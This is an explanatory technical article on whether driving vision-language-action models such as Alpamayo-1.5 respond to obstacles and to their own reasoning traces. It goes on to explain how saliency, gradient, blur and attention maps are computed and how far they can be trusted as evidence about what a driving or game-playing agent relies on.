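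xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + δ v(xₖ, o, r) − ηₖ ∇E(xₖ).

The penalty E grows as the path extends further past a safe stopping point. The gradient ∇E is the direction in which E rises fastest, so subtracting it shortens the path, and ηₖ scales the correction. Suppose the centre of a 4-metre-long obstacle is 20 metres ahead, the car's front bumper is 4 metres ahead of the point that the path describes, and the safety margin is 1 metre. The safe stopping point is then 20 − 2 − 4 − 1 = 13 metres ahead, and the correction shortens any path that goes beyond it. The images, trace, motion history and network weights stay the same.

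When the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position and size, intrusions fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the first set of locations and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the second. At the first set, all the remaining intrusions came from obstacles 8 metres away, where a car or truck left no room to stop. About a quarter of the original intrusions there were therefore probably unavoidable, while the rest could have been avoided. In the second closed-loop test, guidance reduced collisions from 13 in 24 scenes to none.

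The action expert can therefore produce a braking path, so the failure must have another cause. But the penalty acts directly on the path, so the result doesn't show why the action expert failed to brake, or whether it would brake without the penalty if it gave more weight to the obstacle.

In another version of the test, the researchers trained a small network to estimate the obstacle's position from Alpamayo-1.5's own visual representation, instead of supplying the position themselves. This reduced intrusions at the second set of locations from 65.0% to 11.7%. The representation therefore contained enough detail to work out where to stop. One possible explanation for the intrusions is that the action expert never learned to extract that detail, as the small network did from labelled obstacles.

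The evidence that the model "perceives" the hazard is also stronger in CARLA than in the closed-loop tests. Simpler probes trained on CARLA images failed on images from the rebuilt recordings. After retraining, they detected vehicles again, but they were better at telling a vehicle from an empty road than a stopped vehicle from a moving one. A driver needs to tell stopped vehicles from moving ones to know when to brake.

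All the hazards in these experiments were synthetic. Cercola and colleagues point out that real recordings contain very few moments when a car is still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed, because human drivers avoid that situation. This scarcity makes the failure hard to test on real data and may also help explain it, since such recordings reward a model for continuing at its current speed.

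Two other models showed related failures. Senna, which chooses a driving decision in words, often described the stopped vehicle, but it decided to slow down or stop in 12% of cases both with and without an obstacle. Changing the speed in its input did change how often it braked. VaVAM plans from video and doesn't receive the car's speed. It planned fewer intrusions than Alpamayo-1.5 but collided just as often in closed loop, and it left the road in most runs. Leaving out the speed input is therefore not enough to make a model respond safely to obstacles.

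### Rewriting the trace

The most direct way to test whether a model's written reasoning affects its planned path is to change the reasoning and measure how the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the images and motion history fixed, edited each model's own reasoning trace and had the model plan again.

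Any edit might disturb the path a little, even one that leaves the meaning unchanged. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each trace and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of edit = change in path after edit − change in path after paraphrase.

The table gives the average effect in metres. Its last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras, with nothing subtracted. DriveLM adds questions and answers to nuScenes scenes, and PhysicalAI-AV is a set of driving recordings from NVIDIA.

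| Model and data | Trace deleted | Trace replaced by dots | Decision taken from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
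| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to the removal of their reasoning text than to changes in its meaning, while Alpamayo-1.5 reacted more to changes in meaning. All three changes of meaning moved Alpamayo-1.5's path, by 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. This is good evidence that reasoning can partly steer a driving model's actions. Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning text had barely more effect than paraphrasing it, which suggests that the text the model writes itself mostly repeats what the action expert already gets from the other inputs.

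In Manalu and colleagues' tests, rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision moved the end of its path by an average of only 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, though the edits often reversed the decision. Over 6.4 seconds, a car travelling at a steady 9 metres per second covers 57.6 metres, while one that brakes from that speed at 3 metres per second squared stops after 13.5 metres. If the path followed the words, changing "keep going" to "stop" would therefore move its end by about 44 metres. Many edits concerned small sideways movements, which should move the end of the path much less, but that probably does not explain the whole difference.

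A weak response to a false trace can also be good. If someone edits the trace to say that the road is clear when a pedestrian is crossing, a safe model should trust its cameras. These edits therefore measure how much the path depends on the words. A low score means that the trace is a poor guide to why the car moved as it did, but the car may still drive well.

Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the connection between the models' reasoning and their driving, but one pair of models isn't enough to be sure. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 share an architecture, but only Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to only one of the three changes of meaning.

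The researchers also checked whether unedited traces matched their paths. When AutoVLA's trace on DriveLM called for a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes, even though changing the words had little effect on the path. AutoVLA's input includes a driving instruction such as "turn left", which could determine both the words and the path. Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side given in its trace in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance, although changing the words affected its path more than it did AutoVLA's.

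The second figure may exaggerate the mismatch. Alpamayo's traces often describe a small move within the lane, while the test measures whether the path ends to the left or right of the car's initial heading. On a road that bends right, a car could move slightly left in its lane and still end up to the right of that heading.

In a further test, the researchers edited the camera images to remove an object named in a trace. The removed object never appeared in the new traces, so the wording did depend on what was in the scene. But the path did not always match the new trace. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's trace changed from describing a move to the right to describing a move to the left, but its path stayed almost the same.

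In earlier work described by Manalu and colleagues, Song and colleagues compared separately trained models and found that planning could remain strong without reasoning or images but got worse without information supplied as text. They concluded that the reasoning was a by-product of planning. Their comparison shows what a model can learn to do without. To find out what a trained model uses, researchers can edit its reasoning trace.

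*Lost in Fog* (2026) reports a link between Alpamayo-R1's explanations and its path when the sensor data is degraded. Disturbances that changed the model's explanation moved its path by 21.8 metres, 5.3 times as far as disturbances that left the explanation unchanged. A changed explanation could therefore serve as a warning that the path is unreliable. However, the new explanation may not have caused the change in path, because a severe disturbance could alter both.

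### Answering questions about causes

A model might also fail to act on causes because it can't identify them. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) tests this with 7,285 questions about nuScenes scenes. It sorts visible objects into three groups. An active object affects what the car is doing now, such as a green light that lets it proceed. A dormant object has no effect yet but could soon have one, such as a pedestrian waiting by a crossing, whom the *CADET* audit would wrongly treat as irrelevant. A distractor, such as a car parked out of the way, has no plausible effect.

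An AI model drafted the labels, and people reviewed them and made corrections in 46% of the scenes. A later check of 365 questions found errors in 0.8% of them.

Guessing would get 45.8% of the answers right. The best of the 13 models, a general-purpose model called Cosmos-Reason-2, scored 70.6%, and Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%. Chembu and colleagues compare the two as models built on the same language network, and they attribute the gap to Alpamayo-1.5's training for driving. Some of the gap may only reflect the format of the answers, because the benchmark marks an answer wrong if a program can't read it. A score below chance is more likely to come from unusable answers or a consistent bias than from guessing alone.

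Across the 13 models, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with the error of the planned path (−0.1). UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error, 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions. With only 13 models, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Path error here is also displacement error, which planners can keep low even without cameras. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models with better understanding drive better.

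Chembu and colleagues also asked the models to plan for an altered scene, such as one where a green light was red instead. They compared each plan with a reference path built for the altered scene. Alpamayo-1.5's average error was 1.31 metres in the original scenes and 2.70 metres when they described a change and asked what the car would do next. Some other models kept almost the same path, and some swerved wildly. But the images still showed the original scene, so a model that relies more on its cameras than on a written description would do badly on this test and might still brake for a real red light.

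In one scene, the models' reasoning traces were replaced with others that called for conflicting actions, and Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change. Manalu and colleagues found an average effect over hundreds of scenes, so both results can hold if the trace matters in some scenes but not in others.

### Hiding the cause of an accident

Some developers train models in counterfactual reasoning, which means considering what would have happened if something had been different. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested whether this training makes a model's decisions depend more on the real cause of an accident. They trained five small open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on accident videos. Each model had to describe the scene and then choose to stop, slow down or keep its speed. Before choosing, one version of each model also had to reason about what would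 have prevented the accident.

The reasoning made the models more cautious. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose to stop in 45.7% of the cases that required it, up from 21.7%, but kept its speed in only 45.1% of the cases that required that, down from 59.3%. On ordinary videos without accidents, it chose to slow down or stop 69% of the time with reasoning and 25% without. A general preference for braking would produce this pattern even if the model were no better at recognising hazards.

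Oh and Lee then masked part of each video before the collision. They hid the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a random part of the background, and counted how often the decision changed. People changed their decisions much more often when the cause was hidden than otherwise. The models' results were very different. GRPO and GDPO in the table are reinforcement learning methods that the researchers applied after the first round of training.

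| Decisions changed (%) | Cause hidden, no reasoning | Irrelevant object hidden, no reasoning | Background hidden, no reasoning | Cause hidden, with reasoning | Irrelevant object hidden, with reasoning | Background hidden, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 45.5 | 46.3 | 47.5 | 49.4 | 49.8 | 50.8 |
| InternVL2-2B | 40.8 | 36.7 | 38.5 | 45.1 | 40.4 | 41.6 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.2 | 38.2 | 37.3 | 36.3 |
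| InternVL2.5-1B, GRPO | 30.7 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 34.0 | 34.6 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 45.7 | 45.7 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 54.6 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 40.4 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GDPO | 41.7 | 39.9 | 38.8 | 48.4 | 54.8 | 53.1 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 43.4 | 39.6 | 41.4 | 50.8 | 51.9 | 51.3 |

Averaged over all 16 versions, hiding the cause changed the decision in 43.8% of cases, hiding an irrelevant object changed it in 43.5%, and hiding part of the background changed it in 43.8%. Only InternVL2-2B responded slightly more to the cause in both versions.

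These rates are so high that the models may be reacting partly to the masks themselves. If a model picks its answers partly at random, some decisions would also change when the original video was run again. Either effect could hide a modest response to the real cause. Even so, the choice of mask made a large difference to the people's decisions but not to the models'.

Oh and Lee also used token activation maps, which mark the parts of an image associated with each word a model writes. They measured the overlap between the marked area and the object that caused the accident, as a percentage of the total area covered by either. For the words that stated Qwen2.5-VL-3B's decision, the overlap was 17.4% without the reasoning and 17.5% with it. For InternVL2.5-1B, it rose from 7.8% to 8.6%. The maps give no sign that the reasoning tied decisions much more closely to the cause, although the masking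 test is more direct evidence.

The models' extra caution was not a specific response to words about danger either. When the researchers added text to ordinary videos, Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained with the reasoning chose to slow down or stop in 72% of cases after text about a hazard and in 79% after neutral text.

A cautious bias could even improve a model's score on recorded driving, because most nuScenes driving is straight and planning fewer sideways movements can reduce the average error. Oh and Lee also compared two models on 1,676 recorded moments in which the driver moved at least half a metre sideways. The model trained without counterfactual reasoning planned such a movement in 18.9% of them, and the model trained with it did so in 5.6%.

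The accident study tested small general-purpose models that chose among three possible decisions, and none of the models controlled a car. Its results may not apply to larger models built for driving, such as Alpamayo-1.5. But they show that training a model to write about causes can change how often it brakes without making it more sensitive to the cause.

Tying the words to particular parts of the image may work better. *Focus Drive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name an important object and point to it in the image before planning. The model scored higher on NAVSIM than a version that reasoned only in text. That score alone doesn't show whether its plans depend on the object it points to.

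## How are saliency and attention maps made, and what does each measure?

The token activation maps in the accident study are one of several kinds of map that mark parts of an image as important to a network. These maps look alike, but their algorithms measure different things. Some show where the network's internal features are strong. Others show where slightly changing the image, or removing something from it, would alter the output. A network relies on part of an image if changing or removing that part would alter the output, so a map of strong features doesn't measure reliance.

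### VisualBackProp

Studies of driving and drone policies often use VisualBackProp, which Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) developed to debug networks that steer cars. It takes about 2 milliseconds per image, compared with 25 for the established method they tested it against, so it can run while the car is driving.

VisualBackProp works on convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly a certain pattern appears at each place. The next layer does the same to those grids. Deeper feature maps usually have fewer cells, so they locate patterns less exactly. Bojarski and colleagues expected the deepest maps to contain the least irrelevant information, and used them to choose which details to keep from the sharper, shallower ones:

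1. Average all the feature maps in each layer, after setting negative values to zero. This gives one grid per layer.
2. Scale the deepest grid up to the size of the grid before it.
3. Multiply the two grids cell by cell.
4. Repeat with the result and the next shallower grid until the map is the size of the image, then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose an image shows a stopped vehicle at the lower left and a mailbox at the upper right. The network has two convolutional layers, and the second produces two feature maps of two by two cells. One map responds to vehicles and has a 2 at the lower left. The other responds to mailboxes and has a 6 at the upper right. All other cells are zero, so averaging the two maps gives 1 at the lower left and 3 at the upper right. Scaling up the averaged map turns each cell into a block of four.

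| Row of the image | First layer's average | Second layer's average, scaled up | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 6, 0 |
| Second | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 3, 0 |
| Third | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0 |

After division by 6, the brightest mailbox cell is 1 and the brightest vehicle cell is 0.33.

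VisualBackProp doesn't use the braking command in this calculation. Suppose the layer after the convolutions sets braking to 1.5 times the sum of the vehicle map. The command is then 3, entirely because of the vehicle. A different policy might set braking to 0.5 times the sum of the mailbox map, which also gives 3, but entirely because of the mailbox. VisualBackProp produces the same picture for both policies.

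The steering networks in the original paper have the same gap. Each has ten convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The final unit outputs the steering angle. Bojarski and colleagues define a pixel's contribution as its contribution to the last convolutional layer, so the calculation leaves out the fully connected layers. In one of the networks, the last convolutional layer has 128 feature maps of 1 by 17 cells. VisualBackProp averages these maps into 17 numbers, but the fully connected layers receive all 2,176 values and can respond differently to each map. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) acknowledges that this omission makes it hard to say whether the saliency map shows what contributes to the output.

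Even the contribution to the last convolutional layer is approximate. Bojarski and colleagues prove that the value VisualBackProp gives a pixel is proportional to

x Σ_P Π aₑ.

Here x is the pixel's value, the sum covers every path P from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, and the product multiplies the activity aₑ of each unit along the path. The VisualBackProp paper's definition of a contribution also multiplies each aₑ by wₑ / (aₑ + bₑ), where wₑ is the weight of the connection and bₑ is the unit's bias, a constant added to its input. The paper argues that omitting this factor matters little when filters are small, because there are few paths. But the factor can be zero or very large on a single path. For example, a connection with zero weight passes nothing on, but VisualBackProp still counts the path if the units along it are active.

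*Deep Steering* (2017) modifies the procedure by adding each layer's average back after the multiplication, so a detail in a shallow layer can stay visible even if the deeper layers don't respond to it. This variant still leaves out the layers that compute the steering.

The omission matters more for a policy with a recurrent controller, a network that carries a memory from one image to the next. *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks* (2024) describes drone policies of this kind, in which convolutional layers extract features from each image and a recurrent network turns them into a velocity command. The recurrent network is either a liquid neural network with 34 units or an LSTM (a standard recurrent design) about 25 times as large.

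A VisualBackProp map of such a policy would depend only on the current image and the convolutional layers. Changing the memory's contents or how the controller uses the features would not change the map. The map would also be the same whether it was meant to explain the drone's forward speed or its sideways speed.

The controller can still influence the map indirectly if engineers train both parts together, because the convolutional filters then adapt to what the controller uses. A liquid network and an LSTM could therefore have different maps, but the maps would reflect differences between their convolutional layers. To find out what the controllers rely on, engineers would have to change the image and measure how the command changes.

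Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, tested the saliency maps of NVIDIA's steering network PilotNet by shifting parts of the input image. Shifting the highlighted regions sideways changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, and much more than shifting the background. The researchers moved all the highlighted regions together, so the result doesn't show that each one mattered.

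### Gradients and Grad-CAM

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to map which pixels affect an image classifier's score S for an object class:

Mᵢⱼ = max_c |∂S/∂Iᵢⱼ꜀|.

Iᵢⱼ꜀ is the brightness of colour c at the pixel in row i and column j. The brightest pixels on the map are those where the smallest change would affect the score S most. In a driving policy, S could be the steering angle or the braking command. The calculation goes backwards from the output through every layer, so it includes the controller that VisualBackProp omits.

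However, a small change can have no effect where complete removal has a large one. In the invented example, suppose braking is 1.5 times the sum of the vehicle map but can't exceed 2. The formula gives 3, so the command is capped at 2. The gradient is zero because making the vehicle slightly fainter doesn't change the command, but removing the vehicle lowers the command to zero.

Gradient maps of single pixels also tend to be noisy, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes. In *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), the gradient instead determines how much each feature map counts. For an output y and the k-th feature map Aᵏ, usually in the last convolutional layer, the weight is

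αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,

the average gradient over the map's Z cells. The final picture is

ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ),

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Unlike VisualBackProp, Grad-CAM distinguishes the two invented policies. If braking is 1.5 times the sum of the vehicle map, the vehicle map gets a weight of 1.5 and the mailbox map gets zero, so only the vehicle appears. With the other policy, only the mailbox appears.

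When the output is a driving command, the ReLU can hide features that affect it. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to keep only the features that raise a class's score, such as those of a dog for the class "dog". But a stopped vehicle should lower the planned speed. If that speed is 9 minus 1.5 times the sum of the vehicle map, the vehicle's weight is −1.5 and the ReLU removes the vehicle from the heatmap, although it is the only reason the car slows down. Running the method on the negative of the speed makes the vehicle visible again.

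Averaging can also hide a feature whose effect depends on its position. For example, a policy may steer away from vehicles on either side, so the gradients are positive on one side and negative on the other. If they cancel, the vehicle map gets a weight near zero and vehicles don't show up in the saliency map, even though they strongly affect the steering.

Grad-CAM pictures are coarse because the last convolutional layer has few cells. *Learning Vision-based Flight in Drone Swarms by Imitation* (2019) made a gradient-based map of a drone's velocity command from a last convolutional layer of only 8 by 48 cells, then enlarged the map to fit the camera image.

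### Blurring part of the image

Removing information from the image directly takes more computing. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this with agents trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari games. Covering part of the screen with a grey square would add new edges and colours, so they blurred a small area instead:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + B ⊙ M.

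I is the current frame, B is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades out around it. They ran the agent on both versions and gave the point the score

½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²,

where u is the list of raw scores the agent gives its possible actions before converting them to probabilities. Testing every fifth pixel of an 80 by 80 frame takes 256 extra runs, while a gradient map needs only one pass back through the network.

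This comes close to measuring reliance, but the result can be positive even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. If blurring raises the raw scores of all six actions by 1 each, the formula gives 3, although every action keeps its original probability. Because the formula squares the changes, it also doesn't show whether the blur made an action more or less likely. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) describes a version that measures how far the agent's estimate of an action's value falls, which preserves the direction of the change.

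Blur-based saliency maps are harder to interpret when the agent has memory. Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the current frame, but their agents had an LSTM after the convolutional layers, which could carry information over from earlier frames. When the ball approached a strong Pong agent, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle but hardly the ball. The researchers inferred that the agent needed little information from each frame because the ball moved predictably. However, the ball was sharp in all the earlier frames, so the agent's memory of its position and direction could still have influenced the action.

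In a separate test, the researchers reduced every value in the agents' memory by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this changed the agents' output most just before the ball hit the paddle. The researchers caution that the agents may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Testing whether a drone with a recurrent controller relies on an object would require removing the object from several consecutive frames.

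The blur changes pixels without changing anything in the game. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) point out in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that this can produce images the game would never generate, so the agent's response to them may not reflect how it normally plays.

### Attention weights

All of these methods produce a map from a network that is already trained. Attention weights are different because they are part of the network's own calculation. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, accordingly classify attention as a built-in explanation. In a transformer, the weights are

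A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d).

Q contains a query vector for each input and K contains a key vector, each with d entries. The softmax function makes the weights in each row of A positive, with a sum of 1. Each row gives the weights for updating one input from all the others, and an attention map displays these weights. The weights don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply, so the stopped vehicle in the earlier invented policy could have a weight of 0.7 and almost no effect.

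Deeper layers add another difficulty, because their inputs are already mixtures of earlier inputs. Suppose a planner's last layer gives a weight of 0.8 to the lane ahead and 0.2 to the car's speed. The layer before it had already mixed the lane input with the speed, at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and left the speed input unchanged. Much of what the last layer takes from the "lane" is therefore information about speed.

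Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to correct for this. Transformers add each layer's result to what was already there, so rollout gives half the weight to the unchanged input and half to the attention. It then multiplies the weights through the layers. In the example, the lane's share of the plan is

0.5 × 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.28,

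and the speed's share is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.22.

The other half stays with the plan's initial value. The original weights made the lane look four times as important as the speed, but rollout makes the two look nearly equal.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both kinds of weight on a small network that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They compared each word's weight with the effect of blanking that word. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for the original weights and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout can be a much better guide to the effect of blanking a word, at least in a small language model doing a simple task.

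Rollout still ignores the size of the vectors and isn't specific to one output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout gives the same picture whichever class the network favours. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes combining attention weights with gradients of the output to address this.

### Masking what the attention map highlights

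Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, used an attention map to choose regions of the image and then tested whether removing them mattered. Their steering network extracts features from 200 locations in each camera image. The weight of location i is

αᵢ = exp(f(xᵢ, h)) / Σⱼ exp(f(xⱼ, h)),

where xᵢ contains the features at that location, h is the LSTM's state after the previous image, and f is a small trained network. The features, multiplied by their weights, go to the LSTM, which predicts the steering. The controller's memory therefore affects this map directly.

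Kim and Canny expected the map to include regions that don't affect the steering prediction. For example, the network may give weight to trees and bushes where road signs often appear, because only later layers can tell whether a sign is there. To remove these regions, Kim and Canny drew 500 random points, with more in areas of high attention, and grouped nearby points into clusters. They then blacked out the pixels in one cluster at a time and ran the network again. If the steering prediction didn't get worse, they removed that cluster from the map. This eliminated 62% of the highlighted regions in one set of driving recordings and 58% in another.

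These figures show that high attention is often a poor guide to what affects the output. Even a region that passes the filter can be a shortcut.

The choice of measure could remove some shortcuts from the map. Kim and Canny describe the filter as keeping regions that affect the output, but they measure the loss of accuracy when a region is masked. Suppose a billboard pulls the predicted steering away from the human driver's. Masking the billboard would make the prediction more accurate, so the filter would discard the billboard, although an engineer would want to know about it. Measuring the change in predicted steering would avoid this.

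Masking one region at a time, like removing one object at a time, can miss redundant cues, such as two lane markings when either is enough to steer by.

### Token activation maps

A driving model that reasons in words produces many outputs, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, make a separate map for each. They start with

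Aᵢ = ReLU(F wᵢ),

where F contains the model's features for each patch of the image and wᵢ contains the weights that the model's last layer uses to score token i. A patch is bright if its features match the token.

Words that often occur together tend to have similar maps. In one of the researchers' examples, the map for "fork" also highlighted a plate, because the model had already written "plate". To correct for this, they subtract a weighted average E of the maps for earlier tokens, in which more closely related tokens count more:

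refined map = ReLU(D(Aᵢ − sE)).

The number s makes sE fit Aᵢ as closely as possible, and D is a filter that removes isolated bright spots.

This subtraction could hide the reason for a driving decision. Suppose a model writes "vehicle" and then "stop" for an image with two patches, the first showing a stopped vehicle and the second showing empty road. The map for "vehicle" is (4, 0) and the first map for "stop" is (3, 1). The best-fitting s is 0.75, so the refined map for "stop" is (0, 1) before filtering. The subtraction has removed the vehicle from the map for "stop" because it was already in the map for "vehicle", even though it may be the reason for stopping.

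The accident study by Oh and Lee shows little sign of this. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained without counterfactual reasoning, the overlap with the object that caused the accident was 16.4% for words describing the scene and 17.4% for words stating the decision. But this comparison can't rule the effect out, since the overlap for decision words might have been higher without the subtraction.

Li and colleagues call the subtraction "estimated causal inference", although it doesn't involve changing the image. They considered changing the image impractical because it would require too many runs and because a changed image can lead the model to write different text. They therefore judged the maps by how well they matched outlines of the named objects. On a set of captioned photographs, the overlap was 27.4%, compared with 21.2% for Grad-CAM. The maps were therefore better than Grad-CAM at locating the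 objects a model names, but the comparison didn't test whether removing those objects would change what the model writes.

### The methods compared

For each method, the table shows what a bright region means and whether the calculation includes the layers that turn image features into an action.

| Method | What a bright region means | Includes the layers that compute the action? | Alters the image? |
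|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBackProp | Features are strong there throughout the convolutional layers | No | No |
| Input gradient | A small change there would alter the output | Yes | No |
| Grad-CAM | Features there are strong and, on average, small increases in them raise the output | Yes | No |
| Blurring | Removing detail there alters the output | Yes | Yes |
| Attention weights | A layer gives the features there a large weight | No | No |
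| Token activation map | Features there match a word and earlier words do not account for them | Only the weights that score the word | No |
| Kim and Canny's filter | Attention is high there and removal makes the steering less accurate | Yes | Yes |

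## How reliable are these maps as evidence about an agent?

A saliency map can show where in an image a policy gets its information, but not which property of the object there matters. Suppose engineers train a drone to fly towards a target that is a red chair in every training flight. The last convolutional layer of the drone's network has two feature maps, one for red and one for chair shapes. Both are 1 in the cell that covers the target and 0 everywhere else.

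Training could produce any of three policies. One sets the approach speed to twice the sum of the red map, another to twice the sum of the shape map, and the third to the total of the two sums. All three fly towards the red chair at 2 metres per second.

All three policies also produce the same saliency maps. VisualBackProp averages the two feature maps and never uses the speed. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its effect on the speed, but the weighted sum at the target is 2 for every policy (2 + 0, 0 + 2 and 1 + 1). Even blurring the target, a real intervention, lowers the speed from 2 to 0 in every case. The policies differ only when an object has the target's colour or its shape but not both.

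| Object in view | Speed, colour policy (m/s) | Speed, shape policy (m/s) | Speed, policy using both (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red chair | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red box | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue chair | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A sharper map might help a little, since a shape detector responds mainly to outlines. But the chair's outline is also where the red begins, so the map would still be hard to interpret. Painting the chair blue and flying the drone once would settle whether the policy relies on shape or color.

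*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related theorem about ranking features by importance, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. The theorem applies when features go together in the data, as colour and shape do here, so that equally good models can rely on them in opposite orders. No ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. If one drone policy relies more on colour and another more on shape, a faithful ranking must differ between them, so it can't be stable. Averaging over many trained models restores stability but leaves colour and shape tied.

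Engineers can still find out what one particular drone relies on, but they can't assume the answer will be the same after they train the network again.

### Testing claims about game agents

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers to see how researchers had used saliency maps to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning. They found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that used a map as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment. Some would be hard to test. One claim was that an agent playing Seaquest had mistaken a diver for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

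Atrey and colleagues made such claims testable by rewriting them in a standard form: certain objects are bright on the map, so the agent has learned a certain concept, which produces a certain behaviour. They then used versions of two Atari games that let a researcher change the game's state. The game draws a normal screen after each change, which avoids the unnatural images that blurring produces. They tested three claims, each with gradient maps, blur-based maps and maps made by masking whole objects.

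In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks in a wall, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the valuable top rows. The tunnel is often bright on saliency maps, so researchers had inferred that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the whole wall sideways. If the agent had a general concept of a tunnel, the tunnel should have stayed about equally bright. Instead, it faded when the wall moved left and brightened when the wall moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

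The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was on the screen. This weakens the case that a bright tunnel means the agent has a general concept of tunnels. It is weaker evidence about the agent's aim, because the researchers compared maps, not where the agent sent the ball, and a change in an unreliable map doesn't prove that the behaviour changed.

The second test did measure behaviour. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the score display was often as bright on the maps as the player's character, possibly because the agent had memorised a route and used the score to keep its place. The researchers reset the score to zero every few moments, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died sooner, yet the score stayed about as bright as in normal play. The correlation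 between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from −0.10 to 0.29, depending on the kind of map and the change to the score.

The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, since changing the score did harm. But it gave almost no indication of which changes would do harm, or how much.

The third claim was that the agent notices nearby enemies in Amidar, because enemies seemed to get brighter on the maps as they approached. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation between brightness and distance, but their figures for the blur-based maps show a weak one in ordinary play, between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies, so nearer enemies were slightly brighter. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. As with the mailboxes and braking, a pattern in the recordings mostly disappeared when researchers changed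 the feature directly.

These experiments covered two games and one type of network, which had no memory. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeatedly changing the game would work less well for testing an agent with memory. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but can't establish what it is doing without further tests.

### Maps from networks with random weights

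A saliency map should at least depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two ways on image classifiers.

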